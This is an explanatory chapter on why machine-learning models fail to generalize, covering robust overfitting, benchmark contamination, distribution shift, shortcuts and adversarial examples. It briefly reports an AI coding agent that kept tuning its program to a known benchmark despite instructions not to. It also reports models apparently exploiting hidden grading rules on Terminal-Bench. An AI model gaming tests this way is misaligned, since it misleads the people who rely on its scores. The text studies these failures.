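Overfitting remains a problem even with double descent. Wider networks eventually became more robust, but at every width the network was less robust at the end of training than it had been earlier. Longer training and a larger network both make a model more flexible, but they had opposite effects on robustness here.

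The simplest remedy was to stop training early. Plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had come from choosing a good moment to stop. Rice and colleagues also tried choosing the stopping point with 1,000 images held out from training, so that the test set did not influence the choice. The resulting robust error was 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% for the best version of the same network.

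Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation for the gap between training and test robustness. Take an accurate but fragile classifier, f_clean, and protect only the training inputs:

f(x) = yᵢ if x is within ε of a training input xᵢ, and f_clean(x) otherwise.

This model withstands every permitted attack on its training data. It is also accurate on new, unaltered inputs, because it uses f_clean for them. But attacks on new inputs succeed as easily as before, because the protected zones surround only the training inputs.

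Li and Li prove that a network needs relatively few extra parameters to protect its training examples, roughly in proportion to the number of examples times the size of each input. For some distributions, being robust on new inputs takes a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the input size. They also prove, for a two-layer network on simplified data, that adversarial training ends up protecting the training examples. The exponential requirement is a worst case and need not apply to photographs, but it suggests why training may find this solution more easily than one that is robust on new inputs.

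*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is severe at the commonly used perturbation limit of 8/255 and much milder at 2/255. To reduce robust overfitting, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proposes a training objective that accounts for the error in estimating a distribution from a finite sample. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and averaging the model's parameters over time only partly relieve.

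### Fitting the test itself

Developers can also overfit to a benchmark. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes an AI agent that spent a month writing a program to search text for patterns. Luu told it not to overfit to the benchmark, but did not supervise it closely. The program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading program on that benchmark but ten times slower on a different one, not counting the searches that took too long to finish.

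The agent had repeatedly tuned its program to a known test. Repeated use of a test does not always do such damage. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test, models scored lower, but overfitting was not the main cause. Benchmark leakage, in which test questions enter the training data, is a more direct problem.

Language models are especially likely to have trained on test questions because their training text comes largely from the internet, where people also post tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index of 46 terabytes of internet text and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They split each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and classed it as "dirty", or contaminated, if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the text. Twelve benchmarks had non-trivial contamination, which reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading test. For reading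 tests, though, the search covered the passages, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so finding them online does not mean that the answers have leaked. The evidence is stronger for question-and-answer benchmarks, where most of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tests directly whether models trained on test questions, because a question's presence on the internet does not show that a particular model trained on it. The team studied four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with answers, although none of that text was in the input.

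The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the questions in HumanEval, a programming test, in full with their answers, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9%. The team then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

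| Base model | Original average | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first to last under the adjusted score, which gives it no credit for leaked questions, although it might have answered many of them correctly without having seen them. The drop therefore does not show that ERNIE is the weakest model. Its accuracy on the questions with no detected leak, which can be found by subtraction from the published figures, allows a fairer comparison.

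| Benchmark | ERNIE, leaked questions | ERNIE, other questions | The other three models, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 76% | 50% | 48–51% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | 86–87% | 72–85% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 99% | 97% | 88–96% |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE loses its original eight-point lead and scores about the same as the others. On the two easier tests, it still does at least as well as they do. This comparison is rough because the leaked questions may differ in difficulty from the rest, but it suggests that leakage inflated ERNIE's scores without accounting for most of its correct answers.

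The adjusted score is a lower bound only if the team detected every leak. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but different reference solutions, so a model that recites the original solution does not count as leaking. ERNIE reproduced 99% of the HumanEval+ questions, but the strict rule counts only 6% as leaked and leaves it with a score of 79% on that test. If reproducing the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's overall average falls to 60.9.

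The method can also detect leaks that don't exist. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model shown one sentence can work out the other. The method flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models, which accounts for about a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3-preview. The method can also miss real leaks, because a model may have trained on the test without reciting any of it.

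### Changed tasks and fresh tests

Another way to look for overfitting is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. In *Benchleaking*'s tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions.

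Kimi's drop of 15.8 points is unlikely to be due to luck. Even if each task counts as only one independent result, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±12 points. DeepSeek's drop of 13.3 points is about equal to its margin.

The scores may have dropped only because the altered tasks are harder. Two models lost similar amounts, which would be expected if the changes made the tasks harder for any model. Leakage is also less likely than with older tests because, as the research group Epoch AI notes, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and kept the solutions out of the public projects they concern. Running both versions on a model that finished training before DeepSWE existed would help distinguish the two explanations, since any drop in its score could not come from familiarity with the originals.

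On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, *Benchleaking* looked for cases in which a model stated rules that appear only in the hidden grading tests. An automatic judge found such rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Some could be good guesses, such as the vocal ranges the model listed for a four-part choral piece, which are largely conventional. Guessing is a poorer explanation for a result from the study that *Benchleaking* was replicating, in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the rule.

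Developers have begun to abandon tests because the questions leak into models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination of a programming benchmark that the industry had used since 2024. A newer public test works as a replacement only until its questions leak too.

In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead write a new test every six months from recent scientific papers, use it once and then publish it. They divide the gap between a model's score on a public test (P) and its score on a fresh test in the same field (F) by the average of the two, which gives 2(P − F)/(P + F). A model with 80% on the public test and 60% on the fresh one gets 0.29. But the fresh test involves reordering sentences or filling in missing ones, which is a different task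 from solving a mathematics problem. As with MaxxBench, part of the gap may therefore come from a difference in difficulty.

In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measure how well models predict newly published text, from news to computer code, instead of asking them questions. They compared 80 models using material from July 2026. Every model is tested on the same text, so none can gain from a leaked answer key. However, new text can repeat old text, and Tan and colleagues caution that a recent publication date does not by itself ensure that a model has not already seen the test material.

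## Failures in unfamiliar situations

A model can generalize perfectly within one distribution and still fail when the distribution changes. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to a car's emergency braking distances at speeds between 30 and 60 km/h. By a common rule of thumb, the distance in metres is the square of the speed divided by 200, which gives 4.5 metres at 30 km/h and 18 metres at 60. Between those speeds, a line through the two points is off by at most about 1.1 metres. At 120 km/h, the line predicts 45 metres, but the rule gives 72.

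The line has not overfitted. It has only two adjustable numbers, and it would fit new measurements between 30 and 60 km/h as well as it fit the old ones. A straight line and the true curve are almost the same over that range, so the data gave little reason to prefer the curve.

### Three ways a distribution can change

One can split a distribution into how often each input occurs, P(x), and how often each answer is correct for a given input, P(y | x). One can also split it into how often each answer occurs and which inputs go with it:

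P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the answers stays the same. The braking example is a covariate shift because the car travels at new speeds but the same physics applies. Training on measurements at higher speeds would correct the model.

In label shift, how common each answer is changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. The earlier classifier flags 90% of sick people and 2% of healthy ones. In a clinic where 20% of patients are sick, 92% of the people it flags have the disease. In a screening programme where 1% are sick, only 31% do. Accuracy does not reflect this drop, because it rises from 96.4% in the clinic to 97.9% in the programme.

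If nothing else has changed, the analyst can correct for label shift without retraining. Suppose a model calibrated in the clinic gives a patient a 50% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 1. Before any test, the odds of disease are 1 to 4 in the clinic and 1 to 99 in the screening programme. The analyst therefore multiplies the model's odds by 4/99, which gives a patient with the same scan in the programme about a 4% chance of disease.

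In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. Suppose students used to pass the exam if their homework average was above 50, but the school makes the exam harder and they now need 60. If 10% of students average between 50 and 60, the old cutoff of 50 gives the wrong prediction for all of them, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The homework averages look the same as last year's, so an analyst who monitors only the inputs won't notice the change until the exam results arrive.

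A real change of setting often combines all three. A second hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and different diagnostic criteria.

### Rebuilding two famous tests

Researchers can change the distribution even when they try to keep it the same, as the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test showed. In the same 2019 study, Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals, matched the keywords within each class, and had two graduate students label the images, as paid students had done for the original test. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. At least ten paid online workers judged each image, following nearly the same instructions as the original workers.

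The team then tested models from about a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The model with the best original ImageNet score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the effect of tuning, the distribution gap is the effect of the difference between the distributions, and the generalization gap is the effect of sampling luck, though that last term usually means something else. Sampling luck was also too small to matter on ImageNet, since with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most 2 points either way.

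Researchers needed many models to separate the other two gaps, because either gap could produce the same drop in a single model's score. Suppose researchers raise a score by two points, one through a real improvement and one by tuning to the old images. On a fresh test from the same distribution, only the real point would remain. If tuning accounted for more of the later models' gains, scores should have risen more slowly on the new test than on the old one, and the most heavily tuned models should have ranked lower on the new test.

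The results went the other way. In percentages, the new accuracies followed these lines closely:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. The rankings hardly changed, and among the 15 results the team highlighted, no model moved more than three places.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause, and they offered a simple model of how it could produce such lines. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal curve, let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − difficulty). Average accuracy is then

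Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount c on this scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − c.

A single value, c = 0.45, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results to within half a point.

| Classifier | Old test | New test | Predicted with c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
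| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

This fit weakens the team's interpretation that models become more robust as they become more accurate. The best network lost the fewest points of accuracy because it had few borderline images to misclassify. But its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features classifier's error rate less than doubled.

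However, the fit supports the team's view of tuning. If tuning had accounted for more of the recent networks' scores, those networks would have fallen below the prediction, but they did not. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check would not detect a loss from tuning that was about equal for all models.

To find out why the new images were harder, researchers built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how readily workers had picked out each image as an example of its class.

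| Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions had correct labels, yet they differed by 14 points, about the same as the spread among convolutional networks released after AlexNet. The version with a selection share of 73% should have been the closest match to the original images, which had a share of 71%.

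In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in that match. With only about ten workers per image, some unclear images got high selection shares by luck, and the matching procedure treated them as clear ones. After correcting for this, they could explain all but about 3.6 points of the ImageNet drop. Most of the drop therefore came from images that were harder to recognise than their selection shares indicated.

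### Shortcuts

Some shifts do far more damage because the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by whether the ground is grass or sand.

Suppose 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground. A classifier that relies heavily on the ground might get 99% of these right but only 40% of the rest. Its accuracy is

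0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40% = 96%.

If half the animals stand on the unusual ground, the classifier's accuracy falls to 69.5%, even though the classifier and its accuracy within each group have not changed.

A classifier that ignores the ground might be right 95% of the time in both groups. It would score much higher than the shortcut on the balanced data but a point lower on the original test. The shortcut scores higher whenever more than about 93% of the animals stand on their usual ground. A developer who chooses the model with the best test score will then choose the shortcut.

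*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from markers that differed between hospitals, because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. It also describes networks that detected cancer from the staining patterns of particular laboratories. Test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so the scores stay high until someone uses the model somewhere new.

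Reporting a model's accuracy on its worst group reveals when it relies on a shortcut. A common test for this is Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds placed on land and water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained an ordinary network on these images, and it correctly classified 99.7% of landbirds on land but only 57.3% of waterbirds on land.

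Kumar's remedy finds the rare images by blurring the training images and checking which of the network's answers change. Most training birds follow a rule based on the background, so the network can fit them all together, but it has to memorise the exceptions one by one, and these individual fits are fragile. Blurring changed the network's answer for about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds and for 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. Retraining with extra weight on the images whose answers had changed raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

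The method works even though only 169 of the 462 images it picked out were exceptions. Giving extra weight to an ordinary image does little harm, while missing an exception leaves the shortcut in place. Kumar tested one data set with a single training run per method, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to other data.

Delzer and Bender tested remedies under harsher conditions, with little data and almost no exceptions to the shortcut. The most consistent remedy made copies of images, altered them so that the model's answer would change, and added them to the training data. Many other methods needed someone to label the groups, which is often impractical. Having so few examples also made it hard to tell which version of a model was best. For example, if 5% of 1,000 validation images are exceptions, a worst-group accuracy of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about ±14 points.

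Larger and more varied training sets have not eliminated shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 real pictures with a misleading cue, such as ski poles held by someone who is walking rather than skiing, and generated ten similar pictures for each. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly but 50% of those about the generated pictures, where guessing would score 41%.

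These scores are low partly because of how Yang and colleagues selected the questions and cues. They started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and kept a cue only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. The results show that the cues can also mislead models that were not used in the selection, such as o3, but they do not measure how often such cues occur in ordinary use.

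In a more informative experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures with some of the cues and tested it on real pictures with other cues. Its accuracy on the real pictures rose from 35% to 78%, so what it learned applied beyond the specific cues it was trained on. But its overall performance fell by 14%. Someone holding ski poles is usually skiing, so a model that learns to distrust such cues will get some easy cases wrong.

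### Texture in place of shape

Surface texture is a widely studied shortcut in classifying photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) proposed that convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, depend more on local texture than on an object's overall shape. In its best-known example, a network labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Relying on texture causes few errors on ordinary photographs, because an animal's texture and shape usually match.

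A study in the journal iScience in September 2026 compared more than 200 networks with people. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. Some versions were black silhouettes, some were patches of texture without an outline, and some were rows of small copies of the object that kept its details but destroyed its overall shape. Every network did worse than the people on the silhouettes, and no network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions.

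A smaller study, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), tested people and five leading networks on objects that had the outline of one thing and the texture of another. Without shading, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people identified the shape in 87%. The tests were not identical, since the people were told whether to judge shape or texture and the networks were not. But the networks' two figures add up to only about 61%, so a preference for texture cannot explain all the shapes they missed.

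Researchers disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, blames the design of purely feed-forward convolutional networks and argues that more data will not help them. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, calls the gap structural but reports that the iScience paper's leading hypothesis attributes it to training on large sets of passively collected images. If that hypothesis is right, different training could narrow the gap.

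*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* provides some evidence that the amount of training data matters. It compared 50 people with more than 1,000 models on objects whose outlines had been broken into fragments. People stayed accurate, while most models scored near chance, and only models trained on billions of images began to approach human performance. Those models often have newer designs too, so the comparison doesn't show that data alone explains their accuracy. It is still evidence that some networks can learn to use shape.

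### Equal scores, different behaviour

The shortcut classifier scored differently from the one that ignored the ground, but sometimes a test gives both kinds of model the same score. Suppose every cow in the training and test sets stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model that classifies by the animal and a model that classifies by the ground will both score 100%. On new images where half the animals stand on the other kind of ground, the first model will still score 100%, but the second will score 50%.

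Several models can do equally well on the training data and the test, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. They demonstrated it by training the same kind of network repeatedly and changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the examples. The resulting image classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but differed much more on artificially degraded ones. Networks that detect eye disease also differed more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

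A larger test set drawn from the same distribution would not solve this. If the two cues conflict in one case in 1,000, 10,000 test cases will contain about ten conflicts, and the two animal classifiers' accuracies will differ by about 0.1 percentage points. The developer would learn far more from 200 pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass. But to know to collect them, the developer must already suspect that a classifier relies on the ground, and nobody can list every coincidence in a large data set.

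Underspecification also limits what a successful trial in a new setting can show. If a model does well in a hospital's trial on its own patients and the developer then retrains it with the same training procedure, the new version may match the old one on the developer's test but do worse at the hospital.

### Does accuracy predict performance after a shift?

The straight lines that Recht and colleagues found are more encouraging. They suggest that models with better test scores also do better elsewhere, so a developer who improves ordinary accuracy can expect robustness to improve too. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues examined this idea using many models and several kinds of shift. Accuracy before the shift was strongly correlated with accuracy after it for new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images and for wildlife photographs. They also found exceptions,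 including some artificial corruptions and a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

Teney and colleagues showed in a 2022 study that the correlation between accuracy on the original test data and accuracy after a shift can be negative on real data, so that the models with the best test scores do worst after the shift. They argued that earlier studies could miss this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. Networks trained in similar ways tend to use similar features, and one that is more accurate on the test data is then also more accurate after the shift. This relationship may not hold when the models use different features.

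Kumar's Waterbirds results illustrate this. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background, and the ordinary network scored 85.8% overall. Its expected score on a test with the same mixture as the training data is the average of its accuracies for each combination of bird and background, weighted by that combination's share of the training data.

| Training method | Expected accuracy with the training mixture | Accuracy with balanced backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy |
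|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Extra weight on images found by blurring | 96.0% | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Extra weight using the true groups | 95.3% | 92.3% | 85.8% |

The networks' order in the first column reverses completely in the other two, so a developer who saw only the first column would choose the network that does worst in the others. Three networks with one training run each are too few to establish a general trend, but the reason for the reversal is clear from the group results. Giving the exceptions extra weight made the network less accurate on typical birds and more accurate on unusual ones.

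Even where the points fall on a line, the line's slope and height depend on the shift. A developer needs labelled cases from the new setting to estimate them, and with enough of those cases can measure the accuracy there directly.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled cases. One uses the model's confidence. If the model is 90% accurate on familiar data, the analyst finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those cases. If the model exceeds that level on only 80% of the new cases, its predicted accuracy is 80%. This works if the model becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes. A model that uses hospital markers as a shortcut may remain confident even when they lead to wrong predictions.

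*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 data sets using 1,444 trained models. The methods mostly worked for artificial corruptions such as blur, which earlier studies had used most often, but generally failed on natural shifts such as a new camera location or a different population.

Recht and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand small adversarial changes, and this training did not help it with a natural shift. Its accuracy on their new test images was almost exactly what would be expected of an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the original test set.

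### The case for causal features

One possible remedy for shortcuts, which only happen to accompany the answer, is to build models on features that have a causal connection to it. *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) argues that the causes of an outcome still predict it when the surroundings change, while other correlations may not.

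Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of X-rays from an intensive-care ward, where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and an outpatient clinic, where 10% do. Each place prints its own marker on the film. A rule that predicts "pneumonia" from the ward's marker and "healthy" from the clinic's is right 85% of the time without using the lungs. If the two places swapped markers, the rule would be right for only 20% of the ward patients and 10% of the clinic patients, or 15% overall, while a model that relies on the lungs would be unaffected.

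The swap is an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one part of the process that produces the data. Binkyte and colleagues want developers to aim for accuracy under interventions, because a model can improve its ordinary accuracy by using any correlation in the training data. They also cite a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt that agents which are robust across many environments must have learned a causal model of the world. The theorem does not provide a method for learning such a model.

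Using only causes to make predictions would discard a lot of good evidence. Doctors diagnose mainly from effects, such as the shadows pneumonia causes on an X-ray, and these can be reliable as long as the disease produces them in the same way everywhere. A more workable criterion is stability, which means that the relation between the feature and the answer holds in every setting of interest. Causes can also fail this criterion. For example, preparation helps a student pass an exam, but students need more of it when the school makes the exam harder.

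Stable features are also hard to identify. Binkyte and colleagues accept that observational data alone cannot, in general, separate stable mechanisms from coincidences. One approach, invariant learning, trains on data from several settings and favours features that have the same relation to the answer in every setting. With data from five hospitals, it can reject a marker that means different things at different hospitals. But if all five use the same marker for their sickest patients, the marker will look as stable as features of the lungs.

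The causal argument has had limited success in practice. Yu and colleagues conclude that no existing method, including invariant learning, has substantially outperformed ordinary training after a shift. Delzer and Bender note that independent comparisons have sometimes found ordinary training as good as the specialised methods, though their own tests favoured some of these methods when the shortcut was known and strong. The causal argument is therefore most useful when someone already suspects that a model relies on a particular feature, because they can change that feature deliberately, as in the swap of markers, and see whether the model's answers change with it.

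### Driverless cars and closed freeways

A system can have a strong average record and still fail in an unusual situation. Suppose a company's driverless cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Then several of them drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, though nobody is hurt.

The 82% figure is an average over the roads, weather and traffic in which the cars drove. With so many miles behind it, it is good evidence about those conditions, provided that the human drivers in the comparison faced similar ones. It is weak evidence about any rare situation. If closures made up 0.1% of the miles, for example, the cars could have had 20 times the human rate of injury crashes there and 0.16 times the human rate everywhere else. The overall rate would be

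0.999 × 0.16 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.18

times the human rate, which is still 82% fewer injury crashes.

The closure incident shows that the cars could fail where a mistake might be very dangerous. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many closures the cars had handled correctly. The incident caused no injuries, so it does not contradict the 82% figure.

The number of cars involved is also hard to interpret. When several human drivers misread a closure, each has made a separate mistake, even if the same confusing signs misled them all. Cars that run the same software may share a weakness, so several of them entering one closure could be a single failure repeated. If so, it could happen again at any similar closure, and the company would have good reason to pause freeway driving everywhere after one local incident.

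## Failures under malicious inputs

A freeway closure can confuse driverless cars by accident. An attacker would search for such a weakness on purpose and, after finding one, could exploit it repeatedly.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, without changing the correct answer. Spammers were already doing this in the early 2000s. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Researchers also study attackers who act without altering any input, such as an opponent in a game.

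Any claim about an attack depends on its threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and can change. An attacker may have a full copy of the model or only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. The possible changes also vary, from slightly altering every pixel to only putting an object in front of the camera.

### Why an attacker differs from bad luck

The argument that an attacker can defeat an accurate model has four premises:

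1. An accurate model still errs on some inputs, though they may be very rare.
2. A test set is a random sample, so it will probably contain none of these inputs if they are rare enough.
3. An attacker does not draw inputs at random but searches for ones that the model gets wrong.
4. Some of those inputs are within reach, meaning that the search can find them and the threat model permits them.

Therefore, a model can pass its test and still fail whenever an attacker wants it to.

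Suppose a model errs on one input in a million. It has a 99% chance of making no errors on a test with 10,000 cases. But an attacker needs only one input that causes an error and can submit it every time.

An attacker can use a model's confidence score to find an input that causes an error in fewer attempts, because the score shows whether each change to the input has brought the model closer to an error. Similarly, a lock with six dials has a million combinations, and trying them at random can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, but 60 are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit.

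The fourth premise is the most likely to fail, and how strong an assumption it is depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to get any harmful program past a malware filter can rewrite the program freely and may need only one success. Making a camera misread a particular stop sign requires a misclassified image close to the original. Attacks of this second kind can succeed on most images only if most images have an error close to them, even though errors are rare overall.

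### Ten thousand weak clues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a toy model in which an accurate classifier can fail under malicious inputs. The correct answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Here d is 10,000 and η is 0.03.

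A single weak feature predicts y correctly only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is far more reliable because their noise mostly cancels. It has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. In terms of the cumulative normal curve Φ, the accuracy is

Φ(0.03 / 0.01) = Φ(3) = 99.87%.

An attacker now moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the correct answer. The average then has a mean of −0.03y and the same standard deviation of 0.01, so accuracy falls to Φ(−3) = 0.13%. The change is only 6% of the ordinary noise in any single feature, but it is six times the standard deviation of the average.

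If a coin flip decides the direction of each change instead, the changes nearly cancel. They add a standard deviation of only 0.0006 to the average, and accuracy is 99.86%. For changes of size ε, the accuracy is

Φ((0.03 − ε) / 0.01) when the attacker chooses the directions, and

Φ(0.03 / (0.01 · √(1 + ε²))) when they are random.

| Change to each weak feature | Accuracy, chosen directions | Accuracy, random directions |
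|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 98.3% |

The changes an attacker chooses add up in proportion to the number of features, while random changes typically add up in proportion to its square root. With 10,000 features, the attacker's total is typically a hundred times larger. Random changes of any size leave this classifier's accuracy above 50%, because they do not favour the wrong answer. A model that withstands random noise may therefore have almost no resistance to an attack.

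Inspecting the weak features would not expose the attack, because after a shift of 0.06 they have exactly the distribution of genuine inputs from the other class. The strong feature still works because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. A defender could therefore check whether it agrees with the average of the weak features. The two disagree on about 5% of untouched inputs and 95% of attacked ones. But if attackers alter one input in 20, a disagreement is as likely to come from an untouched input as from an attacked one.

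Ordinary training does not avoid the weak features, because each one slightly improves accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues use this model to prove a theorem, covered in the next section, about how avoiding those features lowers accuracy.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied programs that had learned simple games by playing against themselves. It compared the effects of removing some of a program's available moves at random and letting an attacker choose which to remove. The attacker's advantage over random removal was 2.2-fold in a version of poker with 50 states and 4.8-fold in a version with 5,531 states. Further training did not help the programs recover. An attacker who can remove an opponent's moves is unusually powerful, but the comparison is fair because the random disturbance had the same power.

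### Many weak but real features

The toy model is consistent with three well-known explanations of adversarial examples because its features are weak but real, its classifier is linear, and its inputs have many dimensions. Telling these explanations apart requires real networks.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on many faint patterns that predict the answer but that people do not notice. They tested this by altering each training picture slightly so that a network put it in a different class, then relabelling it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these pictures.

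A new network trained on the altered images, with randomly chosen new classes as their labels, classified about 63% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes that another network could learn.

If this explanation is right, one altered input should also often fool several models. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same weak features, so an attack on those features works against every model that uses them. Suppose two classifiers in the toy model each average 5,000 weak features, and the attacker shifts only those that the first uses. The second classifier's accuracy stays at 98.3% if the two share no features, but falls to 50% if they share half and to 1.7% if they share all of them.

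Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the answer, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the answer was below a certain strength.

Real features do not account for every adversarial example. Later in 2019, Nakkiran constructed some that fooled one network by exploiting its quirks. They did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

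### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had earlier blamed the way networks add up their inputs. If a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights wᵢ, then changing every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

When a linear model has many inputs, a tiny change to each one can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear around a typical image for the same thing to happen.

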